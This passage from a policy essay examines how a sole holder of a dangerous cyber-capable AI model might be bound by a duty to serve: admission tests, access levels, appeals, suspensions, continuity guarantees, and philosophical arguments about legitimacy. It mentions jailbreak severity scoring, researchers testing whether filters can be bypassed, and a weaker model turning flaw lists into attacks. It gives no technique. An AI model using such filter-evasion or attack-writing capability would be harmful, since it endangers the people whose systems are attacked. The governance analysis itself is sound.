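Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it makes possible, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A regulator could use such a scale to justify an order like the one in June. But some of the companies drafting it sell models whose jailbreaks it would score, so the regulator would need independent researchers to check the scores.

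No independent researcher has a right to do that work on a restricted model. Since October, individuals have been able to apply for Defense Access, which allows them to analyse malware and confirm flaws. Anthropic reserves research into the most severe attack techniques for Specialized Access, which is open only to organisations. The rule may be prudent, but as with research cannabis, what researchers can get may not suit the question they want to study. An individual would struggle to check a claim about the worst that a model can do.

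### Limits of the comparison

None of these decisions was made under a duty to serve, so they cannot show how well such a duty would work. Neither company has published a list of the applicants it rejected, so outsiders cannot calculate how often similar organisations received different answers. It is also impossible to tell how many attacks the restrictions prevented, because there was no comparable period when the same models were open to everyone.

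Competition also affected the results. ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, before it received Mythos 5. In June Anthropic expected other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, which gave it a strong reason to help defenders quickly. Prices also fell: Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the latest version at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 68% below the April prices for the preview. A sole holder would be under less pressure to admit more users or cut its prices.

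However, a three-month delay could do a defender less harm if nobody but the holder could build such a model. ENISA needed Mythos 5 partly because attackers might soon obtain something similar. A sole holder would still have to keep the weights secure and approve only trustworthy customers for the delay to be less dangerous.

Competition between AI companies did little to protect customers from US government restrictions. When officials restricted Anthropic's models in June, OpenAI also limited its new release at the government's request. Customers could still use Chinese models and older American ones, but they had to wait for the government's decision to use the strongest American models, whichever company they chose.

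## Proposals for access duties in AI and how they would handle danger

In 2026 Anthropic chose the users of its restricted models under conditions that it wrote and could change at will. Several American scholars have proposed laws that would take much of this choice away from AI companies. Most worried about market power over ordinary models, so they wrote in detail about favouritism and only briefly about customers who might use a model to cause harm.

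### What the proposals would require

Vipra and Korinek suggested in 2023 that the leading AI companies might eventually need licences, which they would keep only if they followed rules on safety, prices and quality. The companies would also have to treat similar customers alike, because anyone shut out of a model that much of the economy relied on would be at a serious disadvantage. Vipra and Korinek wanted regulators to watch for favouritism even before a model's general release. OpenAI, for example, had given Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4 while their competitors waited.

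Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, would rather remove a company's conflicts of interest than police them. Their precedent is the Hepburn Act of 1906, which stopped American railways from carrying most goods produced by companies in which they had a stake. A regulator can easily tell whether a company has entered a forbidden business. Equal-access rules are harder to enforce because the regulator has to examine how the company treats each customer, and customers may be afraid to complain about a supplier they depend on. But they accept that keeping the businesses separate is not enough, since a company could still pick its users or charge prohibitive prices. They would separate cloud computing from the businesses built on it, and suggest equal-access rules for chips, cloud services and models.

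Ramzanali and Rajan went further by drafting a model law. It would forbid unreasonable differences in price, speed, volume limits, reliability and access to new versions, including differences that favour the provider's own products or companies it has invested in. A provider could not charge customers for switching to another model, favour its partners when computing capacity is scarce, or use confidential information from a customer's product to compete with it. It would have to publish its prices and its policies on refusing service. The ban would also cover indirect discrimination, which matters when the company cut off is a customer's customer. According to press reports in January 2026, for example, Anthropic restricted its competitor xAI from using Claude through the coding assistant Cursor.

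Ramzanali and Wheeler argue for much the same rules in a short essay that does not discuss dangerous users. Sitaraman is more cautious about details in his October 2026 account of AI as a utility. He stresses that utility regulation has never taken a single form, so lawmakers must decide which parts of the AI industry need it and which tools suit each part. His list of the aims of utility law includes reliable service, fair treatment, universal access and the protection of democracy, but not stopping customers from using the service to hurt other people. Such misuse is the main problem for the holder of a dangerous model, though an electricity company rarely has to worry about it.

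### Whom a provider could refuse

Vipra and Korinek discuss malicious use as a reason to regulate the safety of models. They note that a monopolist's tendency to sell too little could be useful if each sale put outsiders at risk. But their equal-access rule gives a regulator no way to tell a dangerous customer from a safe one. Narechania and Sitaraman say that most platforms must serve all comers "with limited exceptions". They introduce national security as a concern that the failure of one supplier could damage critical infrastructure, and a law that created a sole holder would deliberately create that dependence on one supplier.

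The model law has the most detailed exceptions. A provider would not have to serve a company controlled by a foreign adversary, or one on a US list of sanctioned entities, export-control targets or security risks. These exceptions would be easy to apply, but the model law gives a listed organisation no hearing, so a foreign hospital could lose its right to service because an American official had added it to a list.

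The draft's exception for misuse also appears to contain a slip. It says that nothing in the law requires a provider to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". Ramzanali and Rajan presumably meant that nothing in the law *prevents* a provider from doing so, since elsewhere they want an exception for misuse. As written, a provider that refused a suspected criminal would have to argue that its refusal was not "unjust or unreasonable". A court would probably agree, but a law for dangerous models should not leave this to a judge.

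A bigger gap is that the law would apply only to companies that offer a model to others, so a sole holder that kept its model to itself would have no duties under it.

Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) shows the tension between requiring access to AI and limiting its dangers. It opens with OpenAI's warning that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, then recommends regulating AI as a public utility. In a passage that Ramzanali and Rajan quote, this would include forcing large systems to provide "reasonable rates and access". Help with making a pathogen is among the capabilities least suited to universal service.

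### Rules about access and rules about design

Cohen raises a different objection in *Public Utility for What?* (2026), arguing that utility law is good at securing access to what a system produces but does little about how a company builds the system. A regulator can make an electricity company serve every house at a fair price and still leave it free to burn coal. The United States used separate laws, such as the Clean Air Act, to limit pollution from power plants. Utility regulation can even hinder reform, because established companies fight to keep the arrangements that protect them.

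Cohen is mainly concerned about training data, which she blames for models that invent facts and produce antisocial content. Equal access to such a model would spread its faults more evenly without fixing them. But her argument also applies to dangerous capabilities. Suppose a holder could train either a general model that finds flaws, repairs them and writes attacks, or a narrower one that is good at repairs and poor at attacks. The general model would probably sell better. An access law would govern who could use the model, but not which model the holder built. If the holder chose the general model, the admission test would have to be stricter, and many harmless applicants would fail it because of a decision that no regulator had reviewed.

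A narrow model may prove impractical, since repairing a flaw and exploiting it both require understanding the flaw. Still, a regulator should be able to make the holder investigate the option before training begins. Vipra and Korinek's licences would be a natural place for this condition. Cohen's objection is therefore a good reason to add design rules to an access duty, though only a weak one for abandoning the duty.

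### Public ownership

Some writers want the government to provide AI. Sitaraman's *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024) argues for this on security grounds. He and Narechania recommend a public option, a government service that operates alongside private ones and restrains their prices. Their main example is a public cloud, which would also give researchers affordable computing power. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *After the AI Crash* (2026) suggests that a government could create such a cloud from data centres left unused after a financial crash.

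Governments can also pay for access without owning the supplier. Han (2026), in *Can AI be a public utility?*, describes South Korea's plan to give everyone free, unlimited use of general-purpose AI, with a full launch due in December 2026. Groups led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao would run the services, and the government would cover their operating costs from 2027. Officials compare the ability to use AI with literacy and arithmetic. The plan is universal service in the traditional sense, and it is possible because the services offer ordinary models. Sitaraman surveyed the public AI efforts of nine governments and sorted them into four approaches, which range from paying private suppliers to running a public option.

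A public option depends on having private competitors, which a ban on rival models would eliminate. The government would then have to own the sole holder, in whole or in part. *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (2026) discusses Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to put 50% of the shares of leading AI companies into a public fund. Todd Tucker, who supports public ownership, argues that democratic control is a more important reason for it than money. The post asks Tucker whether his argument applies only to the US government, which matters because at most two governments could each own half of the same company.

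Public ownership might weaken a holder's motive to favour its own commercial products. It would help foreign customers much less, because they have more to fear from the holder's government than from its shareholders. It would also make one government both the supplier and the regulator, and a similar arrangement in the United States worked badly for researchers who wanted cannabis.

Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest cooperatives, which belong to their users. In the early nineteenth century, American legislatures restricted shareholders' voting rights in turnpikes, canals and banks to give customers who owned shares more control over these monopolies. But if approved customers owned the holder of a dangerous model, rejected applicants would have no vote. Outsiders still need a right to be served and someone independent to enforce it, whoever owns the holder.

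### From tiers of access to a right of access

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) comes closer to what a law for dangerous models would need. It sorts AI systems into three tiers. Simple systems for learning would be open to everyone, more capable ones for research and business would require users to register, and the most powerful would be available only to approved organisations, through hosted access. An independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, would set the tiers.

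That body would assess a system's capability, its autonomy, the damage possible in its field of use, and its intended purpose and safety record taken together. It would then assign the system to the highest tier that any of these indicated. A model that could break into a power station would therefore belong in the top tier even if its developer offered it as a teaching aid. This is sensible, because a developer could otherwise avoid the restrictions by describing its product differently.

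Toh and Jain represent the breadth of access to a system by a number X between 0, when nobody has access, and 1, when anyone can download it anonymously. Their rule is

X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)

where the limit B falls as capability C, autonomy A and potential damage D rise, and increases with demonstrated safety S. The rule sets a maximum and no minimum. A holder that served nobody would have X = 0 and would comply perfectly. B also falls to zero at the highest capability they would let anyone build, so outsiders would have the least access to the models they most needed protection from.

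Toh and Jain also classify systems rather than applicants. They would give the strongest systems to "vetted organizations", but do not specify how long vetting may take, whether a rejected applicant is told why, or who hears an appeal. Their proposal is a good starting point for limiting access, but a duty to serve would have to set those rules.

### An admission test and levels of access

The duty could require the holder to give each applicant the level of access it needs, as long as the applicant meets the conditions for that level. For a model that finds and exploits software flaws, the levels might be as follows.

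| Level | What the user may do | Main conditions | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Submit software and receive a list of flaws and fixes | Proof of identity and of control over the software | 2 days |
| Testing | Use the hosted model to find and confirm flaws | Secure accounts, named staff, recorded use | 2 weeks |
| Attack simulation | Have the model write working attacks on listed systems | Background checks, live monitoring, proof of control over every target | 30 days |
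| Research | Study the model itself with fewer filters, in a sealed facility | Approval of the project by an independent panel | 60 days |

A public agency would write the conditions for access, as safety agencies do for railway cargo. The holder could propose changes but could not add conditions of its own. Each condition should be a fact that an inspector can check. "Has had the same legal identity for a year" is usable, while "is trustworthy" would let the holder refuse anyone. An applicant that failed the conditions for one level of access would automatically receive the highest level for which it qualified.

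Even a good test would turn away many honest applicants. Suppose 10,000 organisations apply and 1% of them plan to misuse the model. The test catches 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest ones. It rejects 90 malicious applicants and admits 10, but it also rejects 495 honest ones. About 85% of the rejected organisations are honest, so a regulator should not assume that a refusal probably stopped an attack.

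### Deadlines, reasons and appeals

The law has to specify what happens when the holder misses a deadline. Admitting the applicant automatically would be reckless at the higher levels, but automatic refusal would make the deadline worthless. The agency could instead take over the decision at the holder's expense, and the applicant could use the repair service while waiting.

The holder should tell a rejected applicant in writing which condition it failed. If a full explanation would help criminals cheat the test, the holder could give the sensitive part only to the appeal body and to a security-cleared lawyer for the applicant. The holder could not later change its reason for the refusal, as Anthropic did over Windsurf.

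An appeal should go to a panel that neither wrote the test nor works for the holder. The holder would have to prove that the applicant failed a published condition, and the panel could order admission with extra safeguards. Appeals would help honest applicants but also let in more malicious ones. If the panel in the earlier example admitted 80% of the refused honest applicants and 10% of the refused malicious ones, there would be 396 more honest users, but the number of malicious users would almost double, from 10 to 19. The panel could reduce this risk by starting successful applicants at a lower level of access and reviewing their use after a few months. Abolishing appeals would be worse, since the holder would then have no reason to take care over refusals.

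Many applicants won't appeal, especially if they depend on the holder's goodwill. Auditors should therefore review a random sample of refusals every year, and count long delays and offers of a lower level of access as partial refusals. Suppose the holder rejects 15 of 50 competitors and 5 of 50 similar firms that do not compete with it. Chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in 40. But if there are ten firms in each group, and the holder rejects three competitors and one other firm, the difference is almost no evidence of bias. Few organisations will apply for the higher levels, so auditors would have to read the files and compare individual cases.

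### Ending or suspending service

Ramzanali and Rajan's draft would require a provider to publish its policies on refusing service but sets no notice period. A duty to serve could require the holder to give ninety days' notice before ending service to a customer or withdrawing a model without an equivalent replacement. A sole holder's customers could not use that time to find another supplier, so the holder should also need the agency's permission before leaving a customer without service.

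The holder must be able to act much faster when someone steals an account or starts an attack. It could suspend a user immediately, send its evidence to the agency within a day, and keep the suspension for ten days. Service would then resume unless the agency confirmed the suspension. The holder could not start another ten-day suspension on the same evidence, and if suspending a single account was enough, it could not suspend the whole organisation.

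The same limit could apply to government orders. Under a ten-day rule, the Commerce Department would have had to justify its order of 12 June 2026 to an independent body by 22 June. But a slow or overworked agency might let a justified suspension lapse. The law could reduce this risk by allowing one short extension if a judge agreed that the evidence was serious, and by funding the agency well enough to work at weekends.

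### A foreign government's cyber-defence team

Suppose Chile's national cyber-defence team wants to test the country's electricity grid. It applies for access to attack simulation, because grid operators often cannot tell whether a flaw is serious until someone shows that an attack works. The team can easily prove its identity, and it can get written permission from the grid's operators and open its offices to inspectors. Under the published conditions, the holder would have to give the team access.

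The team might then hesitate to use the service. Live monitoring would give an American company a detailed record of how to shut down Chile's power supply, and a US court or intelligence agency might be able to demand that record. Monitoring would therefore reduce the holder's risk but increase Chile's. Monitors from a third country could instead review the work, keep the encrypted records there, and tell the holder only whether the team had broken a rule. Chile would be more satisfied with this arrangement than a holder worried about missing an attack would be.

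The team's position would also be weak if it broke the rules or if the US government turned against it. Foreign governments are immune from many lawsuits, so the holder could not rely on suing Chile for damages and would probably want a deposit. If the US government added the team to a security list, the model law would remove the team's right to service without a hearing. Toh and Jain's proposal would let an approved government team use the strongest models but would not entitle it to them. The ten-day rule would help Chile only while Congress kept it and the US government obeyed it.

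A government that the United States regards as an adversary would do worse. It could pass every check on its security and still fail because nobody would believe its stated purpose.

### A firm that competes with the holder

A small security company that sells the same tests as the holder would gain the most from an access duty. Its business records, staff and clients are easy to check, and it can show that it has permission to test each system. The neutrality proposals were designed for companies like this. The holder would have to give the company the same model version its own testers use, at the same speed, and could not use the possibility that a larger competitor might buy the company as a reason to refuse.

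Monitoring for misuse would also create a problem, because the holder has to look at what the firm asks the model to do, and this reveals the firm's clients, methods and best ideas. Ramzanali and Rajan would forbid the holder to use this information to compete, but a breach would be hard to prove. The law should assign monitoring to a separate body, or at least to a department whose staff cannot share records with the holder's sales and product teams. Narechania and Sitaraman's preferred solution, keeping the holder out of the testing business, would remove most of the temptation to use the information against the firm.

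The holder could legitimately worry about distillation, which means training a copy of its model on the model's answers. A ban on rival models would make this a crime, but would also make a successful copy extremely valuable. The agency could limit how many answers the firm receives and check them for unusual patterns, as long as the same limits applied to the holder's own testers.

The firm's clients would also need some checking, because the admission test would be pointless if the firm resold unrestricted access to anyone who paid. The firm could offer finished reports to any client that owned the software in question, but a client who wanted to instruct the model directly would have to qualify separately.

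### A university group studying the model

Suppose five academics want to find out whether a clever user could get past the model's filters and use it to attack a bank. They are the hardest of the three applicants to fit into the system because they want to provoke the behaviour the filters exist to prevent and cannot list every experiment in advance. Their computers are also probably less secure than a bank's. A holder that expects embarrassing results has a reason to exaggerate these problems.

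The repair and testing levels would not be enough for researchers, because filters would block many of their experiments. Vipra and Korinek anticipated this problem and suggested giving researchers more permissive access than commercial customers. Toh and Jain would require special access for auditors and people who test safeguards at both of their upper tiers. Neither proposal covers who would choose the researchers or whether the holder could stop them from publishing.

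In the system described here, an independent panel would choose the projects. The group would work in a sealed facility with no internet connection and a fake bank to attack, so a weak university network would no longer be a reason to refuse the group. The researchers would give the holder their findings ninety days before publication. The holder could ask the panel to delay or remove details that would help an attacker, but could not veto the conclusions. This would allow most of the study to go ahead. The main practical obstacle is space, since the panel would have to turn away many good projects if the facility could host only ten groups at a time.

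The system would fail if the group wanted to know why the model was dangerous, because researchers might need to examine the training data or compare versions from different stages of training, and neither is visible in the model's answers. Cohen identified this gap in utility law. The research level would have to include a right to inspect records of how the holder built the model. A public cloud for researchers would not help either, because it would provide computing power but not the model or its history.

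### When defence and attack need the same capability

The levels of access depend on the agency being able to give a defender something less dangerous than an attacker would want. This works well when the defender needs only a repair, but less well when the list of flaws is itself enough to plan an attack. Even a user at the repair level could pass the holder's answers to a weaker model and have it write the attack, as GLM 5.3 did with the Firefox fixes.

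Limiting users to software they control also does not fully protect others who run the same software. Chile's electricity grid runs many of the same commercial programs as grids elsewhere, so an attack that proves a flaw in the team's own copy may also work in Peru or Germany. An honest team would report the flaw to the program's maker, but a government that wanted to spy on its neighbours could keep it secret, having met every condition of the admission test up to that point.

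The holder's records would make it difficult for users to keep the flaws they find secret. The law could require each flaw in shared software to be reported automatically to its maker within a few days, whoever found it. A user could then exploit the flaw only until the maker had fixed it and customers had installed the fix. That could still be a serious risk. If 500 approved users each found one new flaw a week, and fixes took thirty days to reach everyone, users would know about more than 2,000 unrepaired flaws at any time. Cutting the delay to ten days would reduce the number to about 700. Paying for faster repairs might therefore prevent more harm than rejecting another hundred applicants, without denying anyone access.

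Some users would object to automatic reporting. A military agency might want to keep a flaw secret so that it could exploit it, and the duty to serve should not cover the agency in that case. The host government's agencies should face the same rule, though they would probably demand an exemption. If they got one, other governments could reasonably conclude that the arrangement protected American spying while restricting theirs.

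Defence is harder to separate from attack in biology. A laboratory preparing for a dangerous virus may ask how a mutation would help it spread, and the answer would be equally useful to someone who wanted to release the virus. The world also could not protect everyone against it within thirty days. The holder might therefore have to withhold such answers and supply only a finished product, such as a vaccine design that an independent laboratory has checked. Excluded states could be entitled to that product on equal terms, but they would have to trust someone else to decide which threats to study.

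## Whether fair access makes exclusive control legitimate

Even if a legislature gets the details right, and Chile's cyber-defence team, the small testing firm and the five academics all receive prompt and reliable service, they are still barred from building the model themselves, and they never agreed to that. Mike Konczal, replying to the legal scholar K. Sabeel Rahman in *Boston Review*, warns that the language of public utilities can distract from the moral case for regulating a market. Here, the moral case has to show that the excluded parties have no good remaining objection to their exclusion.

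One way to test whether the arrangement is legitimate is to ask whether anyone could reasonably reject it, a standard the philosopher T. M. Scanlon made famous. Roughly, a person can reasonably reject an arrangement that burdens them heavily if a workable alternative would spare them without burdening anyone else as heavily, but not merely because they want better terms.

### Access in exchange for the ban

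The most direct argument treats access as payment.

1. A ban on rival models takes a freedom away from everyone except the holder.
2. A government that takes away people's freedom for the general good owes them a fair return.
3. Service on fair terms is a fair return for the freedom to build.
4. So people who receive such service have no complaint about the ban.

A century-old argument by the American lawyer and economist Robert Hale explains why a holder could not simply answer that the model is its own property. Hale (1923), in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, pointed out that the law forbids people to eat a bag of peanuts until they pay its owner five cents, so buyers are paying to have a legal prohibition lifted. Buyers can usually try another seller, but a worker without property has fewer choices. No law forbids growing food in general, but in a settled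 country the law forbids growing it on any particular piece of land without the owner's consent. A firm under a sole holder is in the worker's position, because property law keeps it from using the holder's model and the ban keeps it from training another. Hale (1922), in *Rate Making and the Revision of the Property Concept*, concluded that an owner collects money for "releasing a pressure exerted by the government", so cutting that income is like cutting an official's salary.

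Bleeding Heart Libertarian's *Are Markets Coercive?* objects that, by Hale's logic, someone who refuses to donate a kidney is coercing the dying patient. Hale might have accepted this, since he insisted that an act can be coercive without being wrong. The exchange argument can avoid this dispute because a ban on rival models limits customers to one possible supplier, while no law limited the patient to one donor.

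The argument is weakest where it claims that service is a fair return, because people give up different things. A district hospital would never have trained a frontier model, so it loses nothing it would have used. France, which has its own AI companies, would lose an industry and some of its independence. The same service at the same price would therefore be a good deal for the hospital but a poor one for France. As Hale noted, a duty to serve lets outsiders end their exclusion by offering the price, but people who can't pay would get nothing.

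A ban might also make the excluded parties safer. Hale cites traffic police, who restrict drivers but leave most people freer to move. If a ban prevents attacks, a bank benefits even if it never becomes a customer. But a state that fears American cyberattacks would get little protection from a ban that left an American company with the only such model.

### From privilege to right

People might be entitled to access anyway. Reslan, Malfacini and Chen (2026), in *Access to Generative AI*, observe that most technologies now considered necessities began as luxuries for the wealthy. They suggest that access tends to become a right once people without it cannot take a meaningful part in society, and they ask whether generative AI is following this path. Frazier (2026), in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, warns that justice and opportunity could go to whoever has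 the largest AI budget. His examples come from the courts, where landlords hire lawyers and tenants don't, and where having a lawyer makes immigrants 35 percentage points less likely to lose a removal case. Better AI on the richer side could widen such gaps.

This is a good argument for access to ordinary models. A tenant may need help with housing law, but hardly anyone needs to write attack code to take part in society. People may still need the results of a dangerous capability. If hospitals cannot operate safely until a model with that capability has checked their software, patients have a strong claim to have the check done. That supports a right to the repair service, but not to the more permissive levels of access.

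A right of this kind would weaken the exchange argument, because a government cannot compensate people for a lost freedom with something it already owed them. If the hospital was already entitled to have its software checked, the government would have to offer something more in return for the ban, such as a share of the profits or a say in how the holder behaves.

### Equal terms

A holder that favours some customers makes the others lose business and insults them by implying that they matter less. The equality argument is that a holder serving everyone on the same terms does neither, so nobody has a reason to resent the arrangement. Frank Pasquale's *Democracy Unchained* (2017), a review of Rahman's work, gives two examples of what utility rules prevent. A cable company cannot charge people more because it dislikes their politics, and it cannot keep raising the rates it charges a business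 until the owner agrees to sell to it.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny regards inferiority as the central wrong in unequal relationships. According to Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, Kolodny finds an inequality of power less objectionable if it is brief, limited in scope, easy to escape or subject to egalitarian rules. Equal terms of access would provide egalitarian rules, but a ban on rivals would make the holder's power hard to escape, and a permanent ban would make that power lasting. Kolodny also thinks that only individual people can rank above or below one another. On this view, equal terms would protect a bank manager in Brazil from ranking below one in Ohio, but Brazil itself could not be inferior to an American company, however much the country depended on it.

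A holder can treat all its customers equally and still treat them badly. On 12 June 2026, for example, Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers. Hale quotes Anatole France's joke that the law, in its majestic equality, forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges. A university and a bank may both be charged $20 a unit, but only the bank can easily afford it. Equal terms satisfy a firm that was losing business to a favoured competitor, but do little for a customer who objects to depending on the holder at all.

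### A right in place of goodwill

Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, named after the Roman republic, is about this dependence. Applied to a sole holder, it gives the following argument.

1. One agent dominates another if it can interfere at will in the other's important choices, even if it never does.
2. A sole holder that may refuse anyone has this power over everyone who depends on the capability.
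3. An enforceable right to service removes the holder's power to refuse at will.
4. So a holder with a duty to serve does not dominate its customers.

Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, imagines a person whose doors are all open but who faces a doorkeeper able to shut any of them. The person can walk through only because the doorkeeper allows it. For the same reason, the Romans thought a slave with a kindly master was still unfree. In an example close to an admission test, Pettit writes that lifesavers would dominate bathers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. Published conditions and an independent appeal would limit that power. Anthropic's October rules do not, because they let the company withdraw access at its "sole discretion", although its customers can still go to other companies.

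A refusal to sell does not always count as interference. Pettit defines interference as removing an option, replacing it with a worse one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. A baker who turns a customer away does not remove the option of buying bread if there is another bakery on the street. A sole holder's refusal does remove the option, because the law has blocked the alternatives, as it had for Hale's worker.

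Pettit is mainly concerned with "basic liberties", the choices people need to live well in their society. He also thinks dominating a group matters because of how it affects the group's members. On this view, a testing firm's lost contract matters less than a hospital's inability to protect its patients.

The theory also partly supports the ban. Basic liberties have to be choices that everyone can exercise at the same time, which is why nobody has a right to drive on whichever side of the road they like. If everyone having a model that can break into most software would be disastrous, a law that forbids everyone to build one need not make anyone unfree. The exception for one holder is harder to defend, because Pettit thinks free people should all have the same basic choices. A republican would ask why anyone should have this power and who controls the one body that has it.

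### The weights and the switch

An enforceable right still gives a customer only a legal claim, while the holder has the model and can switch it off. For a foreign customer, the claim is worth little if the holder's government intervenes. In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit recalls that the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act in the 1760s but declared that it could tax the American colonies in the same way whenever it wished. The colonists complained that Parliament was still their boss, even if a kindly one. Foreign users of Anthropic's models were in a similar position after the Commerce Department lifted its controls in June 2026.

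Some people therefore want the weights published. Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026) describes open-weight models as the one thing that lets activists fight authoritarianism. No company or government can watch or switch off a dissident's own copy. But publishing the weights also gives the secret police a copy, and if the model is good at breaking into phones, they would probably gain more from it than the dissident.

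A better reply for most customers is to guarantee continuity. Under Bostrom's scheme, the data centres stop unless enough countries keep sending messages. With a continuity guarantee, a sealed copy of the model in a neutral country would instead keep serving approved customers unless, for example, six of nine governments agreed to stop it. Washington alone could not then cut off a hospital in Kenya. Any one government could still suspend a suspicious account for a few days while the others examined the evidence.

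This would give thieves a second place to steal the model from, and the neutral country might seize the copy. The risk would be smaller if the copy were an older model, since software makers would already have repaired many of the flaws it could find. But if the theft of even an older model could be catastrophic, the guarantee would defeat the purpose of having one holder.

### A say in what the holder builds

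Customers may want a different model, but a duty to serve gives them no right to ask for one. *Position: The Right to AI* (2025) argues that people should help to shape AI as well as use it, much as residents should help to plan their city. It borrows a ladder of participation that runs from token consultation to real power. A customer who can only complain about bad service is near the bottom of that ladder.

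Similarly, in a passage Pasquale quotes, Rahman defines infrastructure partly by the "subordination, exploitation, or vulnerability" that users risk if they lose access. Besides obligations to serve, he recommends limits on what else the company may do and a public alternative. Rahman's *Infrastructural Regulation and the New Utilities* (2018) adds that the regulators themselves should be more accountable to the public. John Farrell makes the same demand for electricity in ILSR's *How can we change utility governance to give consumers some control* (2025), arguing that a monopoly should not serve its shareholders' interests, because captive customers pay for its decisions.

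Shared governance would meet much of this objection. Pettit thinks citizens need rules that limit officials, ways to challenge their decisions and a part in choosing them. A duty to serve, with published conditions and appeals, partly provides the limits and the means of challenge. To have a part in choosing officials, excluded parties would need seats on the holder's board or on the body that appoints its regulator. They would not have to elect the regulator, since Pettit prefers appointed experts for specialised tasks such as setting interest rates. But if the US president appointed the regulator, Chile would have no part in the choice.

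Sharing control among the members of a board creates its own risk of domination. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) argues that people powerful enough to resist their government are also powerful enough to dominate any individual. Pettit replies that people who might one day combine against someone do not dominate that person yet, because they have not formed a group that knows it has the power. That reply does not work for a board, which already exists and knows it could vote to cut off an unpopular country. The right to service therefore has to be protected from an ordinary vote, as constitutional rights are in many countries. Hale made a related point about industry, writing that taking control from a factory's owner and giving it to officials or a union does not reduce the constraint on anyone else, but only changes who exercises it.

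### A monopoly that works too well

A well-run holder might keep its exclusive control longer than a badly run one. Adam Thierer, another respondent to Rahman, argues that utility regulation has often discouraged new competitors and served the companies it was meant to restrain. LPE Project's *Who's Afraid of Public Ownership?*, written from the opposite political direction, also argues that regulation can shield a monopoly's profits from public anger, and adds that companies have sometimes bribed legislators to get exclusive charters. Fair access could similarly protect an AI holder's monopoly. Satisfied customers would build their defences around the service and stop complaining, while engineers elsewhere would lose the skills to replace it.

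A fixed expiry date would help, because the holder would have to justify its monopoly again. But renewal can become routine. If a ban lasts five years and each renewal has a 90% chance, the monopoly has about a two in three chance of lasting 25 years. A stronger rule would require two-thirds of the excluded states to consent to each renewal. The law should also let outsiders keep working on less dangerous models, so that somebody could build a competitor when the ban ended.

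A fixed end date for the ban could also cause a race, with companies stockpiling chips and preparing training runs in advance. Legislators could reduce this risk by lifting the ban one capability at a time. For example, the ban on models that exploit a particular kind of software flaw could end once most users had installed the patches. The excluded parties would then have a reason to speed up patching, though a holder that wanted to keep its exclusive control would not.

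### What states, firms and researchers could reject

A service contract cannot give a state a deterrent, because a threat to retaliate is hardly credible if a foreign company can refuse to carry it out. An access duty designed for defence would exclude retaliatory attacks anyway. The state cannot reasonably object to that exclusion if nobody may use the model for attacks, since everyone has given up the same thing. It can reasonably object if the host government's military may use the model, because an enforced rule against military use would spare the state that danger without harming anyone else as badly.

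Fair access has a harder time making up for lost independence. Pettit holds that peoples, like individuals, should live free of domination by one another and by multinational bodies. A country with no prospect of building its own model might reasonably accept guaranteed service and a vote, since it would depend on a foreign supplier in any case. A country that could build its own would give up more, and it could reasonably reject a permanent ban if a temporary one would give everyone nearly as much safety. Its objection would be much weaker if even one more holder would make a catastrophe likely, because its own people would be among the victims.

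Firms' losses would be mostly financial, so money can make up for them. A laboratory that had to abandon a half-built model could reasonably ask for compensation, but it could not insist on finishing a product that endangered everyone. Hale's argument applies to the laboratory too, since the law would also have created whatever profits it expected from owning the model. A testing firm has a stronger complaint if the sole holder also sells security tests. Barring the holder from selling them would remove most of the problem with little loss of safety, so the firm could reasonably reject an arrangement without that ban.

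Researchers perhaps lose the least personally, because they can study something else. But if they can't study the model, the public loses its best means of checking the holder's safety claims, including the claim that only one holder is safe. A researcher could therefore reject an arrangement that provided plenty of computing time but no right to inspect the model or publish the results. A hospital or a state could reject it too, since each would have to take the holder's word that the ban is justified.

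### Applicants who fail a fair test

Even a good admission test rejects some honest people. Pettit's standard for such cases is that people who lose out under a law should be able to regard the result as tough luck, with no reason to suspect that the decision-maker was hostile or indifferent to their interests. They can do so only if they share equally in control of the system that produced the result.

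The owners of an honest bank in Ohio could accept a mistaken refusal as bad luck, because they can vote for the legislators who wrote the test and the next mistake could as easily affect someone else. The owners of an honest bank in Brazil that failed the same test would have had no part in writing it. Suppose the test also wrongly rejected 5% of honest American applicants and 15% of honest foreign ones, because foreign records were harder to verify. The Brazilian owners could then reasonably suspect that the people who wrote the test had not cared enough about applicants like them, even if the holder had followed every rule. Seats for foreign members on the body that writes the test would give foreign applicants a way to correct this.

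An honest applicant refused under a fair test still has a claim, because it loses access for the sake of everyone else's safety. Giving it a lower level of access and refunding its application fee would partly meet that claim. An applicant that intended an attack has no claim to the service, but it should still get the same procedure as everyone else. Pettit similarly says that prisoners can keep the status of free persons if the same system of law continues to protect them.

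A state denied access because the holder's government regards it as an enemy would have to obey the ban on other holders while receiving neither the service nor much protection. It could reasonably reject the arrangement unless allowing more holders would be overwhelmingly dangerous. Even then, it would have a claim to defensive help that did not expose the model.

### Is security enough?

Followers of Thomas Hobbes would find exclusive control much easier to justify. Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* that people have good reason to accept an absolute ruler because life without one would be a war of all against all. If many holders of dangerous AI would produce something like that war, then everyone has reason to accept a single holder, even one that gives outsiders no access. Giving them access may still be wise, because it leaves them less reason to race to build their own AI or steal the holder's,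 but on this view the holder does not owe it to them.

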